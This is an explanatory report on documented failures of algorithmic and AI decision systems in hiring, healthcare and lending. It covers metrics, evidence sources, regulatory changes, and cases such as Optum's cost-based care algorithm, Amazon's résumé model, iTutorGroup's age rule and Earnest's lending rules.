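# Real-world AI failures in hiring, healthcare and lending, and their root causes

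## How these systems work and how a failure comes to be known

Employers, hospitals, insurers and lenders use software to help decide whom to interview, which patient to see first, which claim to pay and who gets credit. Some of that software follows rules written by people. Much of the rest learns patterns from past records and applies them to new people, which is most of what people mean by artificial intelligence (AI) in these fields. Newer products often run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text in reply. The vendor builds and sells a system, and the deployer is the employer, hospital, insurer or lender that uses it. When the system goes wrong, it usually harms an applicant, patient or borrower who has seen neither its score nor the reason for it.

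### One decision, step by step

Suppose a company wants software to screen résumés. It starts with ten years of files on people it hired. It then chooses a target, which is the quantity the model will learn to predict. Here, the target is whether a new hire stayed two years and got good reviews. Reviews are a proxy, a measurable variable that stands in for another one, in this case good work, which nobody can measure directly. The files also don't show how rejected applicants would have done, because the company never employed them.

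A training program uses these records to build the model, which scores each new résumé from 0 to 100. The company sets a threshold of 70. Applicants above it go to a recruiter, the human reviewer, who spends perhaps a minute on each. The action for everyone else is a rejection email, and a person may never have opened the file. An applicant could appeal by writing in to ask for a second look, but they would first have to guess that software had read the résumé.

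A hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, goes through the same steps much faster. The past data are electronic health records, and the target is sepsis within the next six hours. The score changes every few minutes as new blood pressures and lab results come in. When the score crosses the threshold, a warning appears on a nurse's screen. The nurse looks at the patient and either calls a doctor, who may order antibiotics, or dismisses the warning. Patients have no equivalent of an appeal, because they rarely learn that an alert fired and almost never learn that one failed to fire when it should have.

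A lending model is trained on earlier loans to predict default, say within two years. The lender might refuse anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 8%, and a small loan may have no human reviewer. Unlike the job applicant and the patient, the borrower gets a statement of reasons. US law requires a lender that refuses credit or offers worse terms to send this statement, called an adverse action notice, and the borrower can use it to dispute a wrong entry or to apply again.

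A mistake at one step can disappear or grow at the next. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) follows clinical AI along a similar chain and warns against treating every wrong output as an injury or assuming that a right output is safe. An accurate alert can still do harm if it sends a clinic more patients than the clinic can see. The paper also cites a study of 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, where reviewers judged a language model's advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits. In 67 of those cases, the advice ended up in the final notes. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse event that the investigators tied to the tool. This may be partly because the model's advice also did good, fully addressing an existing risk in 118 of the 1,469 visits.

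### What the numbers mean

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis. Its sepsis alert fires for 150 patients, 35 of whom have the condition. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 35 out of 50, or 70%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 35 out of 150, or 23%. If the hospital lowers the alert threshold, the same model might flag 300 patients and catch 45 of the sepsis cases. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, but positive predictive value would fall to 15%. A vendor could accurately quote the 90% without mentioning the 255 false alarms that nurses would have to handle.

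Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the original threshold is used at a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis. With the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, the alert catches 7 of them and falsely flags about 120 others, so roughly one alert in eighteen is correct.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Suppose a model gave risk scores of 80 and 40 to two borrowers who defaulted, and 60, 30 and 20 to three who repaid. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A system with a good AUC can still work badly in use. For example, adding 15 points to every score would not change the AUC,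 but it would make a lender with a fixed threshold refuse more applicants.

Comparisons between groups need other measures, such as the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose the résumé screen rejects anyone with an employment gap of more than twelve months, and 360 of 400 men and 260 of 400 women pass. The selection rates are 90% and 65%, so the impact ratio for women is 65 over 90, or 0.72. US guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. The screen doesn't use sex as an input, and the company may not have thought about it, but lawyers call this disparate impact because a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a legally protected group more than others, whatever the intent.

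A low ratio is only a warning, because in a small group one person can account for it. If four men and four women apply, and all the men but only three of the women get through, the ratio is 0.75. Even a solid disparity does not decide a hiring case. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, once a plaintiff shows that a particular selection procedure has a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

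The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the rescission to take effect. By late October the plan had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would remove the agency's guidance on validating hiring tests, but disparate impact would remain in the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still use it.

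### Three meanings of failure

People call a system a failure when it performs worse than its vendor claimed, performs worse than the people or rule it replaced, or breaks the law. A system can fail by one of these standards and not by another.

A system can fail by one standard and succeed by another. If a vendor promises 85% sensitivity for a sepsis alert and the hospital measures 70%, the alert falls well short of the promise. It is still an improvement for patients if nurses with a paper checklist previously caught 50% of cases with about the same number of false alarms. The résumé screen with the rule about gaps might halve recruiters' reading time, as the vendor promised, and select people who stay longer than those recruiters used to pick by hand. It can still be unlawful if the company cannot show that the rule is related to the job. An inaccurate loan model that refuses good borrowers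 in every group at the same rate may lose money without breaking any discrimination law.

Comparing a system with the old way of deciding is often the hardest comparison to make, because nobody may have counted the old errors. Comparing it with the legal standard is difficult for a different reason, because the standard can change while the system stays the same. National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts that from 1977 Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination, included an "effects test", the lending name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A loan model with an impact ratio of 0.72 violated the old rule unless the lender could justify it, but the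 ratio alone does not violate the new one. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the underlying statute.

### How failures come out, and what each source can prove

Researchers with no stake in a product sometimes obtain its scores and compare them with what happened. This is called external validation when their data come from people and places that played no part in building the model, and it is some of the best evidence of accuracy. It raised doubts about the sepsis alert made by Epic, the health-records company. But such studies tend to examine the model and not its effects on people. Retrospective audits commonly end with a prediction or a decision, and controlled experiments often use written cases instead of patients, as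 Sebin and Karaman Sebin note. A good study can therefore show that an alert misses a third of cases but not whether anyone was harmed as a result.

An article in which reporters name affected patients and cite internal documents can show that a failure happened and what managers knew about it, which no outside dataset contains. It usually cannot show how often such failures happen. Leaked documents need careful reading because whoever leaked them chose which ones to release, and a slide that sets a goal for staff does not prove what the staff then did.

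Regulators can demand records, so a formal finding backed by data is strong evidence. Many investigations instead end in a settlement, in which the company pays or changes a practice without admitting anything. A settlement is good evidence of what the company agreed to do, but the account of the facts in it is still the regulator's.

A lawsuit, such as the one against the hiring-software vendor Workday, starts as a set of allegations. If the defendant asks the court to dismiss the case early, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. A plaintiff's win at this stage only allows the case to continue, though headlines often present it as a ruling on the software. The two sides later exchange documents, which can reveal internal records that researchers would not have obtained. The court makes findings only if it goes on to rule on the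 evidence.

### Why counting cases gives no failure rate

A failure becomes known when somebody has both the records and a reason to look at them. Unlike a refused borrower, who gets a letter giving reasons, a job applicant whom software silently rejects has no documents to examine. Some failures go unrecorded even inside the organisation. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 paper on evaluating clinical decision support, describes how this happens when a clinician relies on an AI tool that doesn't flag a disease. The tool logs no output, and the missed diagnosis is recorded as the clinician's omission.

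Systems that work produce no lawsuits and few headlines, so a collection of news stories will make the technology look worse than it is. Academic journals may make it look better. *MDEF-AI* argues that medical research leans towards reporting benefits, because harms such as the slow loss of clinicians' skills take years to appear and are hard to measure. There is no way to know the net effect of these distortions. Thirty hiring tools with documented failures would be 50% of all tools if 60 are in use and 0.5% if 6,000 are. Both figures assume that the remaining tools work, which nobody has checked.

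Which failures become known also depends on what regulators look for. In spring 2026 the CFPB told Congress that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A model with neutral-looking inputs seldom produces such evidence, so a drop in federal findings against lending models would not show that the models had improved.

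In hiring, employers may no longer have to report or keep the data that can reveal a failure. The EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the reports in which employers break down their workforce by sex and race. The law firm Seyfarth stresses that the vote only opened a comment period. National Law Review reports that the agency also plans to drop the requirement to keep records that permit analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity, which are needed to calculate an impact ratio.

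### The thin record of clinical AI errors

Medicine ought to be the best-documented of the three fields, since manufacturers of medical devices in the United States have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, went through the agency's database for 2010 to 2023. They could link 943 reports to the 823 AI devices in their sample. Two product types, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works through a phone app, account for 594 of the reports. (They also state that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of them. Their own count by product type puts the top four at 82%, which is still very concentrated.)

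The reports are also incomplete. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't say whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Two reports were labeled "death", but the text of both indicated that the death was unrelated to the device. Report counts also can't be used to rank products, because the database doesn't record how often each device was used. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the two products with the most reports may simply have the most conscientious manufacturers.

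A bigger problem is that the reporting form has no room for errors that show up only across a group of patients. For example, a device might give each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is a malfunction, since an 80% chance leaves room for being wrong, so no single patient's case would prompt a report. Doctors who find a triage tool useless may also just ignore it without reporting it.

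Other sources do little to fill the gap. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers clearances from 1995 to mid-2023 and finds that 5.2% of the devices had reported adverse events and 5.8% were recalled. Both rates are lower than for other devices on the same route to market. AI devices may be safer, or fewer people may notice and report their errors, and the figures are consistent with either explanation. Trials also provide little information. Of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review from October 2026, two had planned in advance to monitor adverse events and none reported how often clinicians overrode the software. Under-reporting is an old problem in medicine. According to an estimate in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, more than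 95% of the safety events that appear in patients' charts never reach official records.

ECRI (2026), a US patient-safety nonprofit, announced on 25 August that it would start collecting reports of AI errors directly. ECRI said it was doing so because no central body in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. Its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken free and confidential reports on medical devices since 1972, now has a specific route for suspected AI errors, incorrect outputs and unsafe behaviour in clinical or operational use. It also accepts near misses, where someone caught the problem before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, shares its findings with the sender, and issues hazard reports to manufacturers, providers and regulators when it identifies a safety risk.

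The announcement included a survey of 124 people, mostly managers in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported an error that reached a patient or affected a care decision. The sample is small, and the 9% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't show how often using AI leads to such errors. The 35% who were unsure may be the more informative figure, because most respondents are responsible for knowing about these errors.

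ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference that the network had begun to receive AI reports by 18 November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). These reports still depend on somebody noticing an error and submitting it, and they don't include how often each tool ran. Schabacker also announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in the hospitals that use them. He did not give a timetable or name any hospitals.

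## Models trained to predict the wrong thing

A model can predict its target accurately and still be wrong for the decision it supports, and incident reports are unlikely to catch this error. It happens when the recorded variable that the model learns to predict differs from what the deployer needs to know. A hospital wants to know who is sick, but its billing records show how much each patient's care cost. An employer wants to know who would do the job well, but its files show whom it hired. Lenders have the same problem. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) points out that financial data contains income but no variable called "creditworthiness".

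The gap between a proxy and what it stands for predates machine learning. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case cited in the playbook, the US Supreme Court held that a prison system discriminated against women by setting a minimum height and weight for applicants. The job required strength, but the prison system used size as a proxy instead of testing strength directly.

### How an accurate score can mislead

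Write Y for the wanted quantity and Y′ for the recorded target. For a hospital, Y might be the number of chronic conditions a patient has next year, and Y′ the patient's medical costs. The model's score, R, estimates Y′ from what the hospital already knows. One common fairness test, calibration, compares groups of patients who have the same score. With E for an average and N and F for two groups, a model passes on costs if

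E[Y′ | R, N] = E[Y′ | R, F].

In words, patients with equal scores go on to have equal average costs, whichever group they belong to. But a hospital that wants to find sick patients needs equal scores to mean equal illness:

E[Y | R, N] = E[Y | R, F].

Suppose patients who live near the hospital receive $2,000 of care a year for each chronic condition, while those who live far away receive only $1,200 because the journey makes them skip appointments. A model that predicts everyone's costs perfectly would give the same $6,000 score to a nearby patient with three conditions and a distant patient with five. Equal scores mean equal illness only when spending per condition is the same for both groups.

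Now give the hospital ten patients and four places in a programme of extra care.

| Chronic conditions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost, nearby patient | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Predicted cost, distant patient | $1,200 | $2,400 | $3,600 | $4,800 | $6,000 |

The four highest scores belong to three nearby patients and one distant one. A nearby patient with three conditions gets a place ahead of a distant patient with four, even though all the recorded costs and predictions are correct. If the places went to the sickest patients, each group would get two.

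### The care-management algorithm

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Science*, October 2019), examined one widely used product. The product was Impact Pro, from the health services company Optum, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. The researchers had the inputs, the scores, the target and the patients' later health, a combination outsiders rarely get.

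The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th. The main sample covered insured patients between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White.

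The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores.

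Spending explains the difference. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, job and childcare demands, discrimination and low trust in medicine, but their data doesn't show how much each one contributes.

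The study estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating a correction, in which sicker Black patients below the threshold replaced healthier White patients above it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's most quoted result, but a retrained model would not achieve it. The simulation relies on how ill patients later turned out to be, which cannot be known in advance, and it only replaces White patients with Black patients, never the reverse.

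A separate experiment gives a better idea of what retraining can do. The team trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only what they were trained to predict, and tested them on the remaining third. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. Each row describes the 3% of patients whom one model scored highest.

| Target used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
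|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at finding what its developers trained it to find, but the differences are modest. The models differ much more in which patients they select. Training a model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubles the share of selected patients who are Black.

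Doctors' judgment made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled in the real programme. The share was 19.2%, and picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

The study measured who was selected but not what happened to patients who missed out, so it doesn't show how much illness the algorithm caused or failed to prevent.

### What followed

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the model's target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues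 described adding such improvements to a later version of the product as a goal rather than a completed step.

New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, on 25 October 2019. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. They based this demand on the published study, not on findings from an investigation. In a statement on the study's release, UnitedHealth described the algorithm as "just one of many data elements", according to an account in the AI Incident Database.

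Some of the same researchers later worked with insurers, hospitals and government agencies. By 2021 they had replicated the result in other settings, and in their playbook they name a mismatched target as the most common cause of bias they had seen. These organisations chose to work with them, so their experience can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in healthcare as a whole.

### Amazon's résumé model

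The evidence for the best-known hiring case is much thinner, and comes mainly from five unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported that Amazon began building the tool in 2014, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. They wanted it to pick the best five résumés out of 100. The tool gave candidates one to five stars.

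Amazon's team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and also marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to common skills such as writing code, but favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

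A model can learn such a penalty from past hiring rates. Suppose a company hired 100 of 1,000 applicants. Thirty of the 1,000 résumés contained "women's", and one of those 30 applicants was hired. The hiring rate is then about 3% with the word and 10% without it. A model that predicts hiring will count the word against an applicant, whether the gap came from ability, prejudice or chance. Dastin doesn't report what outcome Amazon's models learned from, so their penalty may not have arisen exactly this way. Goodman writes in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union, that software looking for résumés like the old ones is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

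Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms as neutral, but the models could still have sorted candidates in other discriminatory ways using the thousands of terms that remained. They also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results that looked almost random, so removing the penalty against women would still have left Amazon with software that couldn't pick good candidates. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

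There is evidence that the tool failed in development, but it is unclear whether it affected any real applicants. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone, and Amazon didn't dispute that they had looked. The article doesn't give the number of applicants scored or identify any woman who lost a job. Later retellings are often more definite. For example, Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* treats the tool as having been in use.

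Amazon kept pursuing the idea. ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign* (2022) reports that a leaked memo described a newer system called Automated Applicant Evaluation.

Models are still often trained to predict past human decisions. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues tested a model made by their employer, the vendor Eightfold, on roughly 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs. They counted a candidate as successful for getting, for example, an on-site interview, an offer or the job. The model had an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 for the best general-purpose language model, and its lowest impact ratio by race was 0.957. It predicted employers' choices well without large racial gaps in scores, but these results don't show whether high scorers do better work. The vendor pymetrics used clients' current employees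 as positive examples, and according to Massachusetts's attorney general, the student lender Earnest trained a model on discretionary human decisions.

### Why more data would not have helped

People often blame these failures on biased data, and collecting more data sometimes fixes them. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs, and researchers found that it performed worse on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook suggests that developers had trained its algorithm mostly on White patients. Blood oxygen was the right thing to estimate, so more readings from Black patients should improve the device.

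More billing records would not have corrected the care-management algorithm's bias. If the hospital in the earlier example had ten million patients instead of ten, its model would estimate the cost of distant patients, $1,200 per condition, more precisely, but a score of $6,000 would still mean five conditions for them and three for everyone else. In the real case, the cost model that the researchers fitted to the hospital's own patients produced a top group that was only 14.1% Black, and the manufacturer found the same bias in data on 3.7 million people.

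The phrase is partly right, because the costs did reflect unequal care. But the hospital already had the diagnoses and test results needed for a better target. The developers had even used many of the diagnoses as inputs, but they trained the model to predict costs.

Amazon's models may have learned from past hiring decisions. If so, ten more years of similar decisions would have reinforced the penalty. Extra résumés from women would have helped only if the outcomes attached to them measured ability fairly. Cleaner records might have helped with the near-random recommendations, which Dastin's sources blamed on problems with the data.

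Adding more facts about each person can even make matters worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved a condition under which this happens. Let X be the inputs a model already has and Z a possible extra one. If the prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives predictions of Y that are at least as good whenever

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X).

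Among people whose other inputs are the same, an input can rise with the quantity the model was meant to predict and fall with the target it was trained on, or the reverse. Distance from the hospital could be such an input. If two patients have the same number of diagnoses on file, the one who lives further away sees doctors less often and so probably has more undiagnosed illness, but will cost less. A model that uses distance will predict costs better and give the sicker patient a lower score.

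Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the care-management data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Both of their models predicted costs, but one used 150 inputs and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, using the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The researchers also proved that extra inputs generally help when the recorded target differs from the wanted quantity only by random noise unrelated to the inputs. Developers therefore need some idea of why the two differ, which they cannot get from the recorded target alone.

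### When cost is the right target

Optum responded to the study by saying that the researchers had validated its cost model as "highly predictive of cost", Healthcare Finance News reported. That is true, and for some purposes it is enough. An insurer setting next year's budget, or a hospital estimating its spending under a fixed-payment contract, needs to know what patients will cost. If a group receives too little care, a correct forecast has to reflect the lower spending that results. Predicting chronic conditions instead of costs would make the budget less accurate.

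The industry also had reasons to use costs. Claims data records them well, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it measured how accurately they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was somewhat reasonable, because care-management programmes exist partly to save money.

A prediction of total cost is a poor way to decide who gets care. A hospital that wants to help the sickest patients needs a measure of sickness. Even if it only wants to save money, it needs to know which costs the programme can prevent, because some patients are expensive for reasons that extra nursing can't change. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Total cost was the weaker target even for saving money,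 since the patients selected by their model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the patients selected by the model trained on total costs.

### Checking a target before building

Standard accuracy checks will not reveal a mismatch between the recorded target and the quantity the model should predict, because they compare predictions only with the recorded target. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, call this form of bias harder to detect than others. Someone has to write down the intended quantity, including which outcome any "risk" refers to, before looking at which variables are available. The best way to identify that quantity is to ask what decision the score will inform.

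One academic medical center did this for emergency triage, where a widely used rule-based index relies partly on how many resources a patient is likely to use. According to the playbook, emergency doctors and nurses instead listed the critical conditions they wouldn't want to miss. The researchers defined these conditions using diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the records, and found that the index caught them better in White patients than in Black patients. Writing the quantity down can also expose disagreement, as with sepsis, which has several disputed definitions.

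Sometimes no record contains the quantity a model should predict. In a case described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other people. This was true because hospitals treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the prediction to allocate beds would have given them low priority. It needed to know how likely they were to die if everyone got the same care. Correcting the labels would not fix this, because the deaths were recorded correctly. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes this limit in general terms. Developers have to estimate what would have happened under different treatment, which requires assumptions or an experiment.

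The next step is to list who is missing from the data. Like an employer that never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists this problem, known as selective labels, among the hazards of building models to support decisions. Medical records have similar gaps. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) compares two ways of deciding who has diabetes, a blood test and a past diagnosis from a doctor. Risk scores based on diagnoses were too low for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. One of the playbook's partners trained a model only on patients who had taken a blood sugar test, then used it to predict results for the rest. The partner planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk.

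Developers can then train the same model on several candidate targets and compare who each version selects, as in the care-management experiment. They should also divide people into bands by score and compare the groups within each band on several measures of the quantity they want to predict. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) warns that removing racial bias from one measure of health doesn't guarantee its absence from others, so one alternative measure is not enough. The paper proposes treating health as not directly observable and estimating it from several indicators together.

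When the quantity a model should predict is expensive to measure, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a small subset of people and testing the model on them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as prediction targets, using records from only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased target.

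## Rejection rules and inputs that stand in for race, age or nationality

A model with the right target can still reject people because of the group they belong to. It may apply a rule that rejects everyone who meets some condition, such as being over a certain age or lacking a green card. It may also use an input that correlates with group membership and lowers one group's scores more than another's. An applicant who loses 20 points for their college may regain them with a high income, but a rejection rule applies regardless of the rest of the application.

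### Why deleting race from the data is not enough

US law forbids lenders to use race as an input to a credit model, but other inputs can stand in for it. Suppose a lender has records of 200 past borrowers, half from group A and half from group B. The default rate was 5% in group A and 15% in group B, perhaps because group B's families had less money to help them through a bad month. Most of group A went to North College and most of group B to South College, but within each group, graduates of the two colleges defaulted at the same rate.

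| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| North College | 4 defaults among 80 | 3 defaults among 20 | 7% |
| South College | 1 default among 20 | 12 defaults among 80 | 13% |

The lender deletes the column for group and trains a model on college alone, which helps predict default only because it reveals the group. The model predicts a 7% chance of default for North graduates and 13% for South graduates. With a threshold of 8%, the lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.25. It also wrongly refuses South graduates from group A, of whom 5% default, and wrongly approves North graduates from group B, of whom 15% default.

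Now suppose that in both groups, 7% of North graduates and 13% of South graduates defaulted. The model would make the same predictions and the lender would refuse the same people, but college would now be a real sign of risk. The law treats these situations differently. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, describes a "close proxy" as an input that predicts solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic. Using one generally counts as intentional discrimination. An input that predicts in its own right can still have a disparate impact, but the lender may be able to justify using it. To tell which kind it has, the lender must compare default rates within each group, so it needs the attribute it deleted or an estimate of it.

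### The birth date rule at iTutorGroup

iTutorGroup, three linked companies that taught English online to students in China, hired thousands of tutors a year in the United States, according to the EEOC (2022). The agency alleged that in 2020 the group programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that it turned away more than 200 qualified people this way.

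One applicant exposed the rule by applying twice. iTutorGroup rejected her immediately when she entered her real birth date. About a day later she reapplied with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview, HR Dive reported. She complained to the EEOC, which sued in May 2022 after talks with the company failed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. Her test worked because the rule was absolute and immediate. If age had only lowered a score by a few points, both applications might have had the same result.

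The EEOC (2023) announced that the companies had agreed to pay the rejected applicants $365,000, an average of less than $1,825 each. The companies had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, but if they start again, they must notify and interview the rejected applicants. The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023) also bars the companies from screening by age or sex and from asking for a birth date before making a job offer.

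iTutorGroup denied all the allegations, and the decree contains no admission and no findings of fact. The companies also argued that tutors were independent contractors, whom the age discrimination law doesn't cover. The two sides had planned to gather evidence on that question first and on the rejections afterwards, as the Clearinghouse's record of the case shows. They settled before reaching the rejections, so no court established what the software did.

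The alleged fault was a plain rule that a programmer could write in one line, without training data or a learned model, although Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) described the case as the agency's first over AI discrimination in hiring. Seyfarth's *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that the complaint never mentioned AI and that a recruiter could do the same thing with a spreadsheet filter. An employer that audits only its learned models would miss such a rule, but anyone who read the software's settings or compared rejection rates by age would find it quickly.

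Similar rules have excluded people by citizenship. According to Seyfarth, the US Department of Justice settled with 30 employers in 2022 and 2023 over a college recruiting platform run by the Georgia Institute of Technology. The penalties totaled more than $1.6 million. The platform let employers advertise jobs for US citizens only, and in many cases it blocked other eligible students from applying. The investigation began when a student with permanent residence noticed that a paid internship was open only to citizens.

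### Earnest's green card rule and college scores

The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that the student lender Earnest used both a rejection rule and a college-based input. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the office's 10 July 2025 announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. The office's settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, gives the fullest account and closed the investigation without a lawsuit. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing by signing.

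Applications to Earnest generally went through a prescreen, a "quick decline" stage and a risk score. Until 30 June 2023, the prescreen automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card. It did so before they submitted a full application, so Earnest never assessed whether they could repay. The attorney general alleged that this "knockout rule" created a risk of discrimination by national origin, which federal credit law forbids.

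The college-based input was the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average rate of loan defaults among a college's former students. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans turned this rate into a subscore of the applicant's total score, and a higher total meant a better interest rate. The attorney general alleged that the subscore penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. The document doesn't include the size of the gap.

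The rate describes how other people from the same college repaid their loans. Someone who wants to refinance a student loan will often have their own repayment record, which is more direct evidence. The refinancing model began as a scorecard, although the attorney general's announcement refers to unlawful practices "through AI use". People chose the scorecard's inputs and weights because they expected them to predict default.

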